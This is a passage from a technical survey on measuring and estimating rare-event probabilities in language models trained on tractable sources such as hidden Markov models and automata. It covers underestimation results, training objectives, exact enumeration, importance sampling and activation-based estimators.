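LeBrun and colleagues trained further models on 60 fresh batches of 500,000 strings, or 30 million in all, and the errors shrank and then levelled off for most of the distribution. GPT-2-medium's mean perplexity on the source's text was 21.6, compared with 25.4 after training on a million strings, and GPT-2-large was only slightly better, at 21.3. A lack of capacity can't explain this plateau, because a GPT-2-medium network could match the source exactly by copying its weights and rescaling the scores to allow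 for the temperature, though training didn't produce those weights.

To vary the source's entropy, they sampled from it at four temperatures between 0.70 and 1.15 and trained a model on a million strings from each. The underestimation was worse at lower entropy for nearly every level of string probability. This agrees with Borenstein and colleagues' regression, in which networks fitted low-entropy automata less well.

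Rare strings also tend to be long, so their errors might be larger only because they add up over more tokens. To check, LeBrun and colleagues multiplied the average error per token by the number of tokens. The actual errors on long sentences were larger than this estimate, so the error per token must also be larger in long sentences.

### Why the average error had to be negative

Part of this result is arithmetic. Averaged over strings drawn from the source,

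average of log [p_M(x) / p_S(x)] = −KL(p_S ‖ p_M)

which is below zero for every imperfect model. Sampling from the source favours strings that are more likely under the source than under the model. If the test strings came from the trained model instead, the average error would be +KL(p_M ‖ p_S), and the same model would appear to *over*estimate. Large overestimates are also necessarily scarce among the source's strings. The average of p_M(x)/p_S(x) over them is at most one, so at most 1% of them can be overestimated a hundredfold.

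Two of the findings are information about the networks because they don't follow from the identity: the networks underestimate most strings, and their errors are worst for rare ones. In the earlier example, where the source's outcome probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 and the model's are 0.999 and 0.001, the average error is negative, yet the model slightly overestimates 99% of draws. The identity would also hold if the errors were the same at every level of rarity or worst for common strings.

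The trend with rarity is hard to interpret, though. Suppose one sorts the test strings into bins by their source probability. For the strings in a bin B,

average error in B = log [p_M(B) / p_S(B)] − KL(p_S(· | B) ‖ p_M(· | B))

The log-ratio of the totals shows whether the model gives the bin as a whole too little probability. The KL term measures how much the model's distribution within the bin differs from the source's, and it always pulls the average down. Suppose the errors in a bin are normally distributed with a mean of −2 nats and a standard deviation of 2. The model then underestimates 84% of the strings, and the median string's probability is too low by a factor of 7.4. The bin's total probability is still exactly right because a few large overestimates make up the difference.

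LeBrun and colleagues report the average error in each bin, which doesn't separate these two effects. Their results therefore don't show whether the model would give too little probability to an event that contains many rare strings.

### Where the missing probability goes

If a model gives too little probability to some strings, it must give too much to others. LeBrun and colleagues looked for these overestimated strings by applying 30 successive random edits to each of the 500,000 test strings, swapping, deleting, inserting or substituting tokens. They scored all 15 million results with the GPT-2-medium model trained on 30 million strings. After a few edits the model's probabilities were about right, and after more edits they were too high. Among strings that were equally rare under the source, the model underestimated the intact ones and overestimated the heavily edited ones. It also overestimated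 strings of random tokens. This result is not mathematically guaranteed, because the edited strings are not a sample from either the source's or the model's distribution.

Still, these errors are ratios. If a garbled string has a source probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰, a model that makes it a billion times too likely still gives it a probability of only 10⁻¹⁴¹. One has to look at the text the model generates to find out where the probability went.

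*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of this kind, using a small LSTM trained on image captions as the source. It found the same underestimation of real strings and overestimation of damaged ones. Text sampled from a trained LSTM had a perplexity of 31.6 under the source. The source's perplexity on its own text can be no higher than 22.6, which was the trained LSTM's perplexity on that text. So the trained LSTM's output was, on average, at least 0.33 nats per token less likely under the source than the source's own output. This is a substantial misplacement of probability, though a training set of only 10,000 strings probably exaggerates it.

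A neural source has no structural zeros, which are strings the source assigns a probability of exactly zero. If the source were a hidden Markov model or a grammar, the same edits would often produce such strings, and the trained model's error on them would be infinite.

### Rare transitions

With a finite automaton as the source, an experimenter can examine the error on one transition at a time. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues extend their split of the KL divergence by state to transitions and symbols. For a deterministic automaton, let v(q) be the expected number of visits to state q in one string. The split by transition is then

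KL = Σ_{q,x} v(q) p_S(x | q) × average of log [p_S(x | q) / p_M(x | history)]

where each average is over the source's histories that lead to q. Adding up the terms for each symbol x gives the split by symbol.

A transition's average log-ratio is negative when the model tends to make that transition too likely, whereas a state's average KL divergence is never negative and so doesn't show the direction of the error. The split by transition is therefore the most informative for rare events, because the probability of a run of tokens is a product of transition probabilities, and its error depends on whether each one is too high or too low. The split by symbol can hide these errors, because an overestimate in one state may cancel an underestimate in another.

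Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used these measures to study how a network's error depends on how often its training text contains some target, such as a particular symbol or any transition out of a particular state. In the *correlational* version of the experiment, they drew ordinary corpora from many automata and recorded how often the target occurred. In the *causal* version, they used the binning semiring to generate corpora with a prescribed count, so that the count no longer depended on the automaton. They trained transformers and LSTMs, with about 128,000 parameters each, on both kinds of corpus.

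| Automata | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One hand-made structure that includes a parity task | 200 sets of transition probabilities, 80 of them also with prescribed counts | The causal and correlational curves differ, and the LSTM learns parity better than the transformer |
| Random structures with 50 states and 10 symbols | 952 structures, 97 of them also with prescribed counts | At low counts the two curves run in opposite directions |
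| One random structure with 40 states | 400 sets of transition probabilities, plus 10 with prescribed counts | The curves differ at most of the states shown, in some cases by about a factor of ten |

The parity task consists of strings that start with b and contain an odd number of b's. To predict when such a string can end, a network must track whether the count so far is odd or even, and a single mistake reverses the answer. As the number of parity examples grew, the transformer's error in the "odd" state levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. The rarity of a transition alone therefore does not predict the error on it, because two networks can differ greatly on the same transition in the same corpora.

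For the 50-state automata with prescribed counts, the error on a symbol fell as the symbol became more frequent, as expected. In ordinary corpora, the error first rose with frequency, peaked at about 250 occurrences, and then fell. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues explain the initial rise by noting that the automata that naturally produce few occurrences of a symbol also happen to be easier to learn.

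For example, suppose the error after N occurrences is 1/N for an easy automaton and 10/N for a hard one. If nearly all the corpora with 50 occurrences come from easy automata, and nearly all those with 250 come from hard ones, their average errors are about 0.02 and 0.04. The error appears to double as the count rises from 50 to 250, although for either kind of automaton it would fall to a fifth.

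If a corpus is built to contain a transition ten times more often than its source would produce it, a network trained on the sampled symbols would tend to learn an inflated probability for that transition. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues avoid this by training on the automaton's exact next-symbol distribution at every position. The prescribed count then changes how much training the transition gets, but not the probability the network should learn for it.

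These counts are low only by the experiment's standards, since even 250 occurrences in a corpus of at most 2,000 strings is far from rare. The results provide little evidence about events that never occur in training, and are most useful as a warning about method. LeBrun and colleagues' trend is also correlational, because rare strings differ from common ones in length, vocabulary and much else, and the paper's check addresses only length.

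The two-state example shows how to separate rarity from pattern length. Adding two more x's to the run of seven in tokens 2 to 8 makes the event a hundred times rarer, but it also adds two more factors that the model can get wrong. Lowering the chance of moving from the calm state to the alarm state from 0.01 to 0.0001 gives the same probability, 2 × 10⁻¹¹, with the original seven x's. If a model's error grew in the first case but not in the second, the cause would be the pattern's length and not its rarity. Plotting a model's error against p_S(E) for a mixed set of events can't distinguish these explanations.

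### Evidence from grammars

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat LeBrun and colleagues' string-by-string comparison using a transformer trained on strings from a hidden Markov model or a grammar. Some recent work is relevant to parts of their findings.

*Unraveling Syntax* tests a small transformer trained to a very low average loss on nested parentheses. The test contexts were valid but unlikely, and they grew either by adding material at the same depth of nesting or by nesting more deeply. The correct next-token distribution was the same in every context. The model's error stayed low as contexts got longer at a fixed depth, but grew as the nesting got deeper. Both kinds of context become rarer as they grow, so rarity alone can't explain the difference. A benchmark whose rare events all came from long, shallow strings might overstate how well the source's probability substitutes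 for the model's.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, derive how much data a network needs to learn a rare grammar rule. The task is to infer the label at the top of a tree from the tokens at the bottom. If a rule has probability f, the statistical evidence for it has a variance proportional to f², while the sampling noise from P examples has a variance proportional to f/P. The evidence stands out once P is large compared with 1/f, and the full formula is

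P* = v m^(L−1) / f

for a grammar with L levels, v symbols per level and m rules per symbol. With two levels and 25 symbols and rules, a rule with probability 0.01 needs about 62,500 examples, and one with probability 0.001 needs ten times as many. Experiments with convolutional networks matched the learning curves that this predicts.

For next-token prediction, however, Cagnetta and colleagues found that the rule probabilities affect only the details of the learning curve and not its overall rate of decline. This result concerns the average loss, so it doesn't show that the rarest rules are learned as quickly as the others.

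*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict the fourth token of a sequence from the first three. The transformer learned sparse grammars, roughly those in which a few rules carry most of the probability, much faster than dense ones. On dense grammars, the two stages of learning took times proportional to V and V³, where V is the vocabulary size, but on sparse grammars both took times proportional to √V. Even if sparser grammars also have lower entropy, this need not conflict with LeBrun and colleagues' finding on entropy, because the two studies measured different things. A network could quickly learn the few common rules of a sparse grammar and still be badly wrong about the rest.

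*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) reports a result similar to LeBrun and colleagues' for models that generate graphs. On one dataset, the rank correlation between patterns' frequencies in the training data and in the output was 0.91 for common patterns but only 0.42 for rare ones. Across datasets, the probability missing from the output was concentrated in rare patterns. The paper compares the output with a finite dataset rather than a known source, so even a model that perfectly matched the underlying distribution would miss some rare patterns and rank others incorrectly by chance.

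### Ways of narrowing the gap

The source's probability would be a better approximate reference if the difference between p_M(E) and p_S(E) were smaller. Published studies propose several ways to reduce this difference, but none of the studies below tested its method on the probability of a rare event.

LeBrun and colleagues' plateau suggests that more training text alone won't fix a model's errors on rare strings. In heavy-tailed sources, new items also keep appearing as the training data grows. Cagnetta and colleagues recount a theory of a learner that only memorises, in which the k-th most common item has probability proportional to k^−(1+a). After P examples, the chance that the next item is new falls in proportion to P^(−a/(1+a)). Halving this chance takes four times as much data when a = 1, but 2,048 times as much when a = 0.1. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025)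 makes the similar point that a larger sample keeps adding items seen exactly once. The two-state source is easier to learn in this respect, because all its runs of x's follow the same rule, which a network can learn from short runs.

**The full next-token distribution.** Ordinary training uses one sampled token as the target at each position. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues instead use the source's probability for every token, which the forward algorithm can also compute for a hidden Markov model. In the two-state example, the next token after a long run of a's is x with probability 0.00275. Ten thousand such positions contain about 27 x's, enough to estimate this probability to within about 19%, while the full distribution gives it exactly at each position. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues chose this method because it needs less data, but they didn't compare it with training on sampled tokens.

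It removes noise from the targets but does not change which histories the network sees. The expected loss differs from the ordinary one only by a constant, so a history that occurs once in a billion strings still has almost no influence on training.

**Other training objectives.** Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, add a penalty for generating text that is unlikely under the source:

loss = −η × average of log p_M(x) over the source's strings − (1−η) × average of log p_S(x) over the model's strings

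Computing the second average requires p_S, which an exactly solvable source provides. In their synthetic tests, the source sampled each token based on the previous one, and between 10% and 90% of transitions were impossible. Of the six objectives they compared, a mixture of the forward and reverse KL divergences worked best, and their own objective came second when they used the true p_S.

Such a penalty works well for rare events that a model produces too often. For the earlier model that copies the two-state source except that it produces the run of seven x's 1.98% of the time, KL(p_S ‖ p_M) is only 0.02 nats, while KL(p_M ‖ p_S) is 0.30 nats. If the model instead makes the run 10,000 times too rare, both divergences are below 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats, so the penalty doesn't help.

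Ji and colleagues' objective, called TaiLr, multiplies the loss on each token by a weight

p / (γ + (1−γ)p)

where p is the model's probability for that token and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. It reduced the overestimation of damaged strings, and the samples' perplexity under the source fell from 31.6 to 26.9. But the weight is smallest for unlikely tokens, whether they are mistakes or genuine rare events. With unlimited data, the best possible model under this objective gives a token with true probability p_S the probability

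max(0, (c p_S − γ) / (1−γ))

where c makes the total equal one. With γ = 0.1, after a long run of a's in the two-state example, b's probability falls from 0.103 to 0.015 and x's falls to zero, so the model could never enter a run of x's from there. Ji and colleagues put a lower limit on the weights, which softens this effect, and their best setting for story writing was a γ of about 10⁻⁵, which would affect only much rarer tokens. Even so, the objective improves the quality of typical text at the expense of rare text, which is the wrong trade for this purpose.

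**Oversampling rare events.** The exact conditional sampler described earlier can generate any number of strings with seven x's. If one training string in ten comes from this sampler and the rest come from the source, a model trained without correction would learn to give the event a probability of about 10%. The standard correction is to weight each string by its probability under the source divided by its probability under the mixture. For strings in the event, this weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

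| Training method | Strings in the event | Weight of each | Their share of the total weight | p_M(E) after perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Oversampled | 10% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Oversampled with corrective weights | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Oversampled, with the full next-token distribution as target | 10% | 1 | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

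The corrective weights restore the right answer, but the event again has almost no influence on the loss. The benefit is less noise: Rotskoff, Mitchell and Vanden-Eijnden (2020), in *Active Importance Sampling for Variational Objectives Dominated by Rare Events*, show that this kind of sampling reduces the variance of the learned solution. However, they study problems from scientific computing in which rare events dominate the objective, whereas a rare event in language modelling contributes almost nothing to it.

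*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares oversampling scarce data, which means showing it more often, with giving it a larger weight in the loss. The two are equivalent when every training step uses all the data. With the usual small random batches, oversampling gives less noisy updates and faster learning but increases the risk of overfitting. The experiments are on languages with little training text. A larger weight would do nothing for an event absent from the training set, so only oversampling applies in that case.

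The last row of the table combines oversampling with the full next-token distribution as the training target. This is a proposal that appears to have no published test. It needs no corrective weights, because the target after each history is the source's exact distribution however often that history appears. The model described earlier gives another x a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1 after three or more x's. In ordinary training on 100-token strings, this mistake adds about 0.0006 nats to the loss per string. With one string in ten drawn from the event, it would add at least 0.07 nats, and training would be far more likely to correct it.

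This approach can only improve the model's predictions after histories that someone thought to oversample. It also can't supply a target after a structural zero, such as a string that begins with x.

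## Finding the trained model's own rare-event probability

Better training can bring p_M(E) closer to p_S(E), but measuring the remaining gap requires a calculation on the trained model. For a few events, three runs of the transformer are enough to compute p_M(E) exactly. For most others, exact computation is infeasible, but the source can still help by supplying strings that belong to the event.

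### Why the forward algorithm fails on a transformer

The forward algorithm is fast because it merges all prefixes that lead to the same state, but a transformer's predictions may differ after any two prefixes. In the most general case, as Suresh and colleagues note, a model's state is the entire text so far, which leaves nothing to merge. A well-trained transformer will give nearly the same predictions after many prefixes, but merging those prefixes would give the probability under an automaton that resembles the transformer, which raises the same doubts as using the source.

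Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that a general shortcut is very unlikely to exist. They build a model whose first m tokens are random bits, which set the m variables of a logical formula to true or false. If these values satisfy the formula, the model ends the string there, and otherwise it adds one more token first. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, but the probability that the string ends straight after the m bits is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. Counting those assignments is #P-hard, meaning that a fast method would also solve a large class of counting problems that have no known fast solution. The recogniser for this event only has to check the string's length, so the difficulty comes entirely from the model.

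A transformer trained on the two-state source is unlikely to contain anything like this worst case, but limited numerical precision doesn't rule such cases out. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies fixed-precision transformers that accept or reject strings. Each accepts the same strings as some finite automaton, but for some transformers the smallest such automaton is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

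### Listing every string

Adding up p_M(x) over all the strings in the event gives its probability without sampling noise. With three tokens there are 531,441 strings of length 12 and about 3.5 billion of length 20, which is slightly fewer than the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples Wu and Hilton used for each reference value.

A program can store the transformer's intermediate results for a prefix and reuse them for every string that begins with it. Covering all strings of length 12 then takes one step for each of the 265,720 shorter prefixes, compared with 2.1 million steps without reuse. At length 20, reuse reduces the number of steps from 23 billion to 1.7 billion.

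Often a much larger saving comes from stopping as soon as a prefix settles whether the event has happened. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so the program can ignore them. For the event "seven x's in a row, somewhere in the text", it needs only the prefixes that end with the first such run:

| Length of text | All strings | Prefixes that end with the first run |
|---|---|---|
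| 8 | 6,561 | 3 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 243 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1.6 million |
| 30 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 94 billion |

If the run has to fill tokens 2 to 8, only the first token is free, and the whole event consists of three prefixes:

p_M(E) = Σ_{s = a, b, x} p_M(s) × p_M(x | s) × p_M(x | sx) × … × p_M(x | sxxxxxx)

One forward pass of the transformer on each prefix gives all the factors of that prefix's probability, so three passes give p_M(E) exactly, apart from rounding. The sum for p_M(E) includes the string of eight x's, which is impossible under the source but has nonzero probability under the model. Three passes also give the probability of seventeen x's in a row, which is far too rare to estimate by plain sampling.

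This method quickly becomes impractical with larger vocabularies. In *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) estimated how likely a neural network was to produce a given symbol for the first time exactly K steps ahead. With vocabularies of 29 to 98 symbols, they computed exact reference values only up to K = 4. For longer horizons, they used importance sampling with many samples instead.

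### Sampling from inside the event

Importance sampling draws strings from a convenient distribution q, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference with a weight:

p_M(E) = average over x from q of [p_M(x) / q(x) if x is in E, and 0 if not]

The formula holds for any proposal that can produce every string in E that the model can produce. The estimate is then unbiased at any sample size, as *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) notes, although a poor proposal can make it extremely noisy. The perfect proposal would be the model's distribution conditional on E, which would make every weight equal p_M(E). But constructing that proposal generally requires the probabilities one is trying to find.

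A tractable source provides a substitute. Let the proposal be the *source's* distribution conditional on E, so that q(x) = p_S(x) / p_S(E) for every string in the event. Substituting this into the formula gives

p_M(E) = p_S(E) × average over x from p_S(· | E) of [p_M(x) / p_S(x)]

as long as the source can produce every string in the event. Everything on the right is computable. The source and the recogniser, run in parallel, give p_S(E), and the exact conditional sampler of Snæbjarnarson and colleagues can supply the strings. The forward algorithm then gives p_S(x), and one run of the transformer gives p_M(x). Every string drawn belongs to the event, so the number of strings needed depends on how much the ratio varies between them and not on how rare the event is.

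If tokens 2 to 8 are all x's, the conditional source produces only two beginnings, "axxxxxxx" and "bxxxxxxx". For the model that gives 0.11 instead of 0.1 for an x after any x, the ratio of model probability to source probability is 1.1⁶ = 1.77 for both, so a single string gives the right answer, 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. A more realistic test is a run of seven x's anywhere in 100 tokens, which has a source probability of 3.25 × 10⁻⁷ and far too many strings to list. The table gives approximate results for both of the earlier distortions.

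| Probability of x in the model | Average ratio | p_M(E) | Error with 100 strings | Plain samples for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 after any x | 1.77 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4% | 10¹¹ |
| 0.01 after three or more x's | 0.0001 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3% | 3 × 10¹³ |

A real transformer makes small errors at every position, and these make the ratio vary more. If the log-ratios within the event are normally distributed, their variance is twice the KL divergence between the two conditional distributions, p_S(· | E) and p_M(· | E). Call this divergence D. The relative error from n strings is then

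√((e^{2D} − 1) / n)

| D (nats) | Strings needed for 10% error |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 35 |
| 1 | 640 |
| 2 | 5,400 |
| 5.2 | 3.3 million |

Over 100 tokens, the smallest gaps that Feder and Urbanke measured add up to about 0.15 nats, and Jumelet and Zuidema's gap of 0.052 nats per token adds up to 5.2. Those figures describe ordinary text, and the divergence inside a rare event may well be larger. This kind of exponential growth isn't limited to the normal case. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) cites a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis that importance sampling needs a number of samples exponential in the KL divergence from the target distribution to the proposal. It therefore helps to cut each string off once the event has occurred, since later tokens add noise to the ratio and no information.

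The identity follows directly from standard importance sampling, but no published study appears to have used it to find a trained transformer's rare-event probabilities. The closest work is *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which samples language model outputs that must obey a strict format, such as a valid function call. Dang, Song and colleagues fit a hidden Markov model with up to 16,384 states to text from Llama-3.1-8B and combine it with an automaton that recognises the format. The combined model guides sampling from the language model, and weights correct for the mismatch. Their hidden Markov model is an approximation learned from the transformer, whereas in a benchmark the transformer learns from the source. They also aim to produce good samples and do not need the event's probability.

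*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) describes a simpler method that uses the tractable model's event probability in place of the language model's, without correction, just as one might use p_S(E) in place of p_M(E). In its tests, a hidden Markov model fitted to GPT-2 Large failed to capture how the text so far affects what comes next.

### When the estimate goes wrong

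The conditional source never draws strings that the source can't produce (structural zeros), so if the event contains any, the identity gives only the model's probability of the remaining strings, which is a lower bound on p_M(E). For example, the earlier model sometimes starts with x and then gets stuck repeating it. Its probability of producing at least seven x's in a row within the first eight tokens is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. If the model is otherwise perfect, the identity returns 2 × 10⁻⁹, and every string drawn has a ratio close to one, so nothing in the sample suggests an error.

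A few strings with enormous ratios can have the same effect. Suppose a model has memorised one typical 100-token string that contains seven x's in a row, and produces it with probability 10⁻⁶. The event's true probability under the model is then about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. But that string makes up around 10⁻¹⁶ of the event's probability under the source, so no feasible sample will include it, and the estimate will be about 3.25 × 10⁻⁷, a quarter of the true value.

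The usual diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, calculated from the weights w of the strings drawn:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

It equals n when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single string dominates. A low value is good evidence that the estimate is unreliable, but a high value is weaker evidence that it is reliable, because the formula uses only the sampled strings. In both of the examples above, the value would be close to n.

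A better safeguard against structural zeros is a proposal that covers more strings. LeBrun and colleagues' random edits would produce suitable ones, but the weight requires q(x), and a given string can result from many different edits of many different originals. It is easier to perturb the source itself. If the calm state emits x with probability 0.001 and a with probability 0.899, the result is still a hidden Markov model, so the exact sampler and the forward algorithm work as before, but no string is impossible. Dorman and colleagues combine several proposals into a mixture, and the same can be done here:

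q(x) = ½ p_S(x | E) + ½ p_S′(x | E)

where p_S′ is the perturbed source. No weight can be more than twice what it was under the original proposal, so the mixture costs little when it turns out to be unnecessary. For the model that gets stuck on x, about one draw in 200 would start with x. Ten thousand draws would include about 50 of these, enough to reveal the problem and to estimate the event's probability to within about 14%.

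The mixture doesn't help with the memorised string, which is still only one of a vast number, but Boyd and colleagues' hybrid method may. It first runs a *beam search*, which extends only the most promising partial strings at each step, to find strings that belong to the event and have high probability under the model itself. It adds up their probabilities exactly and uses importance sampling to estimate the rest of the event's probability. On four datasets, the hybrid was consistently more accurate than beam search or importance sampling alone.

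When the ratio varies too much because the model fits its source poorly, the source can instead steer the transformer's own sampling. Let h be the source's probability that the finished string will be in E, given the text so far. At each step, the sampler multiplies the transformer's probability for each token by the value of h after that token, and then rescales the results to add up to one. The weight works out as

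p_S(E) × Π_t [Σ_v p_M(v | x₁ … x_{t−1}) h(x₁ … x_{t−1} v)] / h(x₁ … x_{t−1})

Each factor differs from one only where the transformer's errors change the chance of reaching the event. Confusing a with b during a long calm stretch therefore adds very little noise. Dang and colleagues weight partial strings by a similar look-ahead probability. In their function-calling test with 16 parallel samples, accuracy was 71.5% using a hidden Markov model with 1,024 states and 71.6% using one with 16,384, so the look-ahead doesn't need to be very precise. However, the transformer has to generate these strings one token at a time, whereas it can score a finished string in a single pass.

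Two independent checks take little compute. The first is to compute the exact probability of seven x's in a row in 12-token texts, structural zeros included, which takes 243 model runs. The importance-sampling estimate should agree with it. The second is to estimate the probability of a less rare event in 100-token texts by plain sampling, which can reveal errors that appear only at late positions. Under the source, a run of four x's occurs in about one 100-token string in 3,000, so a million samples from a similar model would give roughly 300 hits and an error of about 6%. If an estimate passes both checks, any remaining large error must come from something specific to long runs in long texts, such as the memorised string.

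### Distances between a network and an automaton

We wouldn't need to check events one at a time if an algorithm could compute the distance between the transformer's whole distribution and the source's. Some comparisons between two hidden Markov models take only polynomial time. De la Higuera and colleagues review algorithms that test whether two such models define the same distribution, and algorithms that compute the Euclidean distance between their distributions.

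*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether an automaton and a recurrent network with unlimited numerical precision define the same distribution. Such networks can simulate any computer program. The paper constructs one that gives a string of n a's the probability 1/2^(n+1), as a one-state automaton does, unless the simulated program halts. Deciding whether the two are equivalent would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Since a distance is zero only when two distributions are equal, no algorithm can compute any distance between such networks and automata in general.

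The problem becomes decidable if the networks are guaranteed to define valid distributions and the question is only whether some string's probability differs between the two models by more than a threshold c. A program can list strings until the unlisted ones have a total probability below c under both models. But the problem is NP-hard even for strings of limited length, and Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that this remains true for LSTMs and for networks with finite precision. The answer would also tell us little about rare events. Even if no string's probability is off by more than 10⁻⁶, an event with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹ could be hundreds of times too likely under the trained model.

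### Models with weights set by hand

If the designer sets a transformer's weights so that it carries out a known automaton's calculation, the automaton's exact event probabilities are also the model's. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives one such construction for automata whose current state can be described in a restricted kind of temporal logic. The transformer has one internal number per state to indicate whether the automaton is in that state, and its output layer turns these numbers into next-token probabilities. For recurrent networks, *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* shows that representing an arbitrary deterministic automaton requires at least a number of neurons proportional to the number of states times the number of tokens.

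Hidden Markov models need a different construction. Their forward probabilities are updated at each token by multiplying by a matrix fixed for that token. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues, 2024) constructs a transformer that multiplies these matrices in neighbouring pairs, then combines the pairs into fours, and so on, so about seven rounds cover 100 tokens. The result is exact if attention selects a single position and special layers do the multiplication. With ordinary softmax attention and ordinary layers, it is accurate to any chosen precision, but the layers' width grows with the fourth power of the number of states.

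For rare events, ε must be extremely small because it limits the absolute error in the forward probabilities. In the two-state example, the forward probabilities after "axxxxxxx" sum to only 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, so even 1% accuracy needs an ε of about 10⁻¹¹. The construction also produces only forward probabilities, which a further step must convert into next-token probabilities.

The greater drawback of a hand-built model is that it has none of the accidental behaviour, such as memorised strings and half-learned rules, that makes rare outputs worth estimating. Its internal numbers may also take only a few distinct values, so an estimator that fits a smooth curve to them could fail for reasons that don't apply to trained networks. An estimator that follows gradients would get no signal through attention that selects a single position, because small changes in the scores usually leave the selection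 unchanged. Hand-built models are more useful for checking the code that produces the reference values. If the model copies the source exactly, the ratio p_M(x)/p_S(x) should be one for every string. If the designer builds in the 0.11 distortion, the estimate for seven x's in tokens 2 to 8 should be 1.77 times too high.

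## Running and scoring estimators on these models

Given a reliable value for p_M(E), one can measure the errors of estimators run on a trained model. Wu and Hilton's methods, and a later one by Parulekar and Liu, estimate how often a random input makes the model rank a target token first. Other methods estimate how often text sampled from the model contains an event, and these suit the two-state example better.

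### Searching for inputs that trigger the target

Wu and Hilton's *independent-token gradient importance sampling* (ITGIS) favours input tokens that are likely to trigger the target. It assumes that the input distribution chooses each token independently. The program runs the model on a batch of inputs and computes the gradient of the target's *logit*, the score that softmax turns into a probability. The gradient gives a rough estimate, g_i(v), of how much token v at position i would raise that logit. The program then draws new inputs from

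q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) × exp(g_i(v) / T)

where p_i(v) is the original probability of v at position i, and the temperature T controls how strongly the gradients count. It updates g after each batch. The estimate is the usual importance-sampling average, in which an input that triggers the target has a weight equal to the product of p_i(x_i)/q_i(x_i) over all positions.

ITGIS misses combinations. If a target appears only when two particular tokens occur together, neither token may look useful by itself. *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* (MHIS) therefore works with whole inputs and aims at the distribution

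q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(s(x) / T)

where s(x) is the target's logit on input x. It gets there by a random walk. At each step it proposes changing one token, using the gradient to choose a promising replacement, and accepts the new input x′ with probability

min{1, [p(x′) exp(s(x′)/T) φ(x | x′)] / [p(x) exp(s(x)/T) φ(x′ | x)]}

where φ(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The constant that would make q sum to one cancels from this ratio. It also drops out of the estimate, which is the sum of exp(−s(x)/T) over the visited inputs that trigger the target, divided by the same sum over all visited inputs.

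If the temperature T is too high, the walk rarely finds the target, and if T is too low, the walk rarely visits ordinary inputs, which dominate the sum in the denominator.

### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Activation methods run the model on ordinary inputs, record the activations from which it computes its logits, and extrapolate to values that would give the target the highest logit. They don't need to find an input that triggers the target.

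Wu and Hilton's baseline, the *Gaussian logit difference*, measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit for each sampled input. It fits a normal curve to these differences and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the target's logit reaches the highest. This takes almost no computing, but it relies on the far tail of a curve fitted to the middle of the data.

*Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) uses more of the geometry:

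1. Record the final activations for n inputs and rescale them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This step is called *whitening*.
2. Find the point closest to the mean at which the target would rank first, and take the direction from the mean to that point.
3. Split every activation into its component along this direction and the remainder.
4. Combine every component with every remainder, and count the fraction of combinations in which the target ranks first.

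With n = 2¹⁶ there are 2³² combinations, the same as the number of samples used for each of Wu and Hilton's reference values. The program doesn't have to check each combination, because the logits are linear in the activation. For each remainder, the winning components therefore form an interval, and the program uses a sorted list to count how many fall inside it. The weak step is treating components and remainders as independent, since whitening only makes them uncorrelated.

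Parulekar and Liu's method, *gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting* (GA-AMLS), replaces this recombination with a gradual search. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the whitened activations and starts with 2,000 of them, called particles. Each particle's score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the event is a score of at least zero. The method sets a threshold at the 60th percentile of the scores, discards the particles below it, and replaces them with copies of the survivors. Each copy then makes 900 small random moves that follow the fitted distribution and keep its score from falling below the threshold. The method repeats these steps with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiplies the survival fractions to estimate the event's probability.

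About 40% of the particles survive each level, so reaching an event with probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels, or about 41 million moves. Each move uses only the last layer of the model.

The result is the event's probability under the *fitted* distribution, and averaging doesn't remove an error in that fit. Parulekar and Liu repeated their runs five times and found that variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the errors. They also tested 12 target tokens on the hexadecimal inputs, varying the tail of the fitted distribution. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. Only one was that low with their default setting, which has a heavier tail, and none were with a still heavier one.

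### Estimators for sampled text

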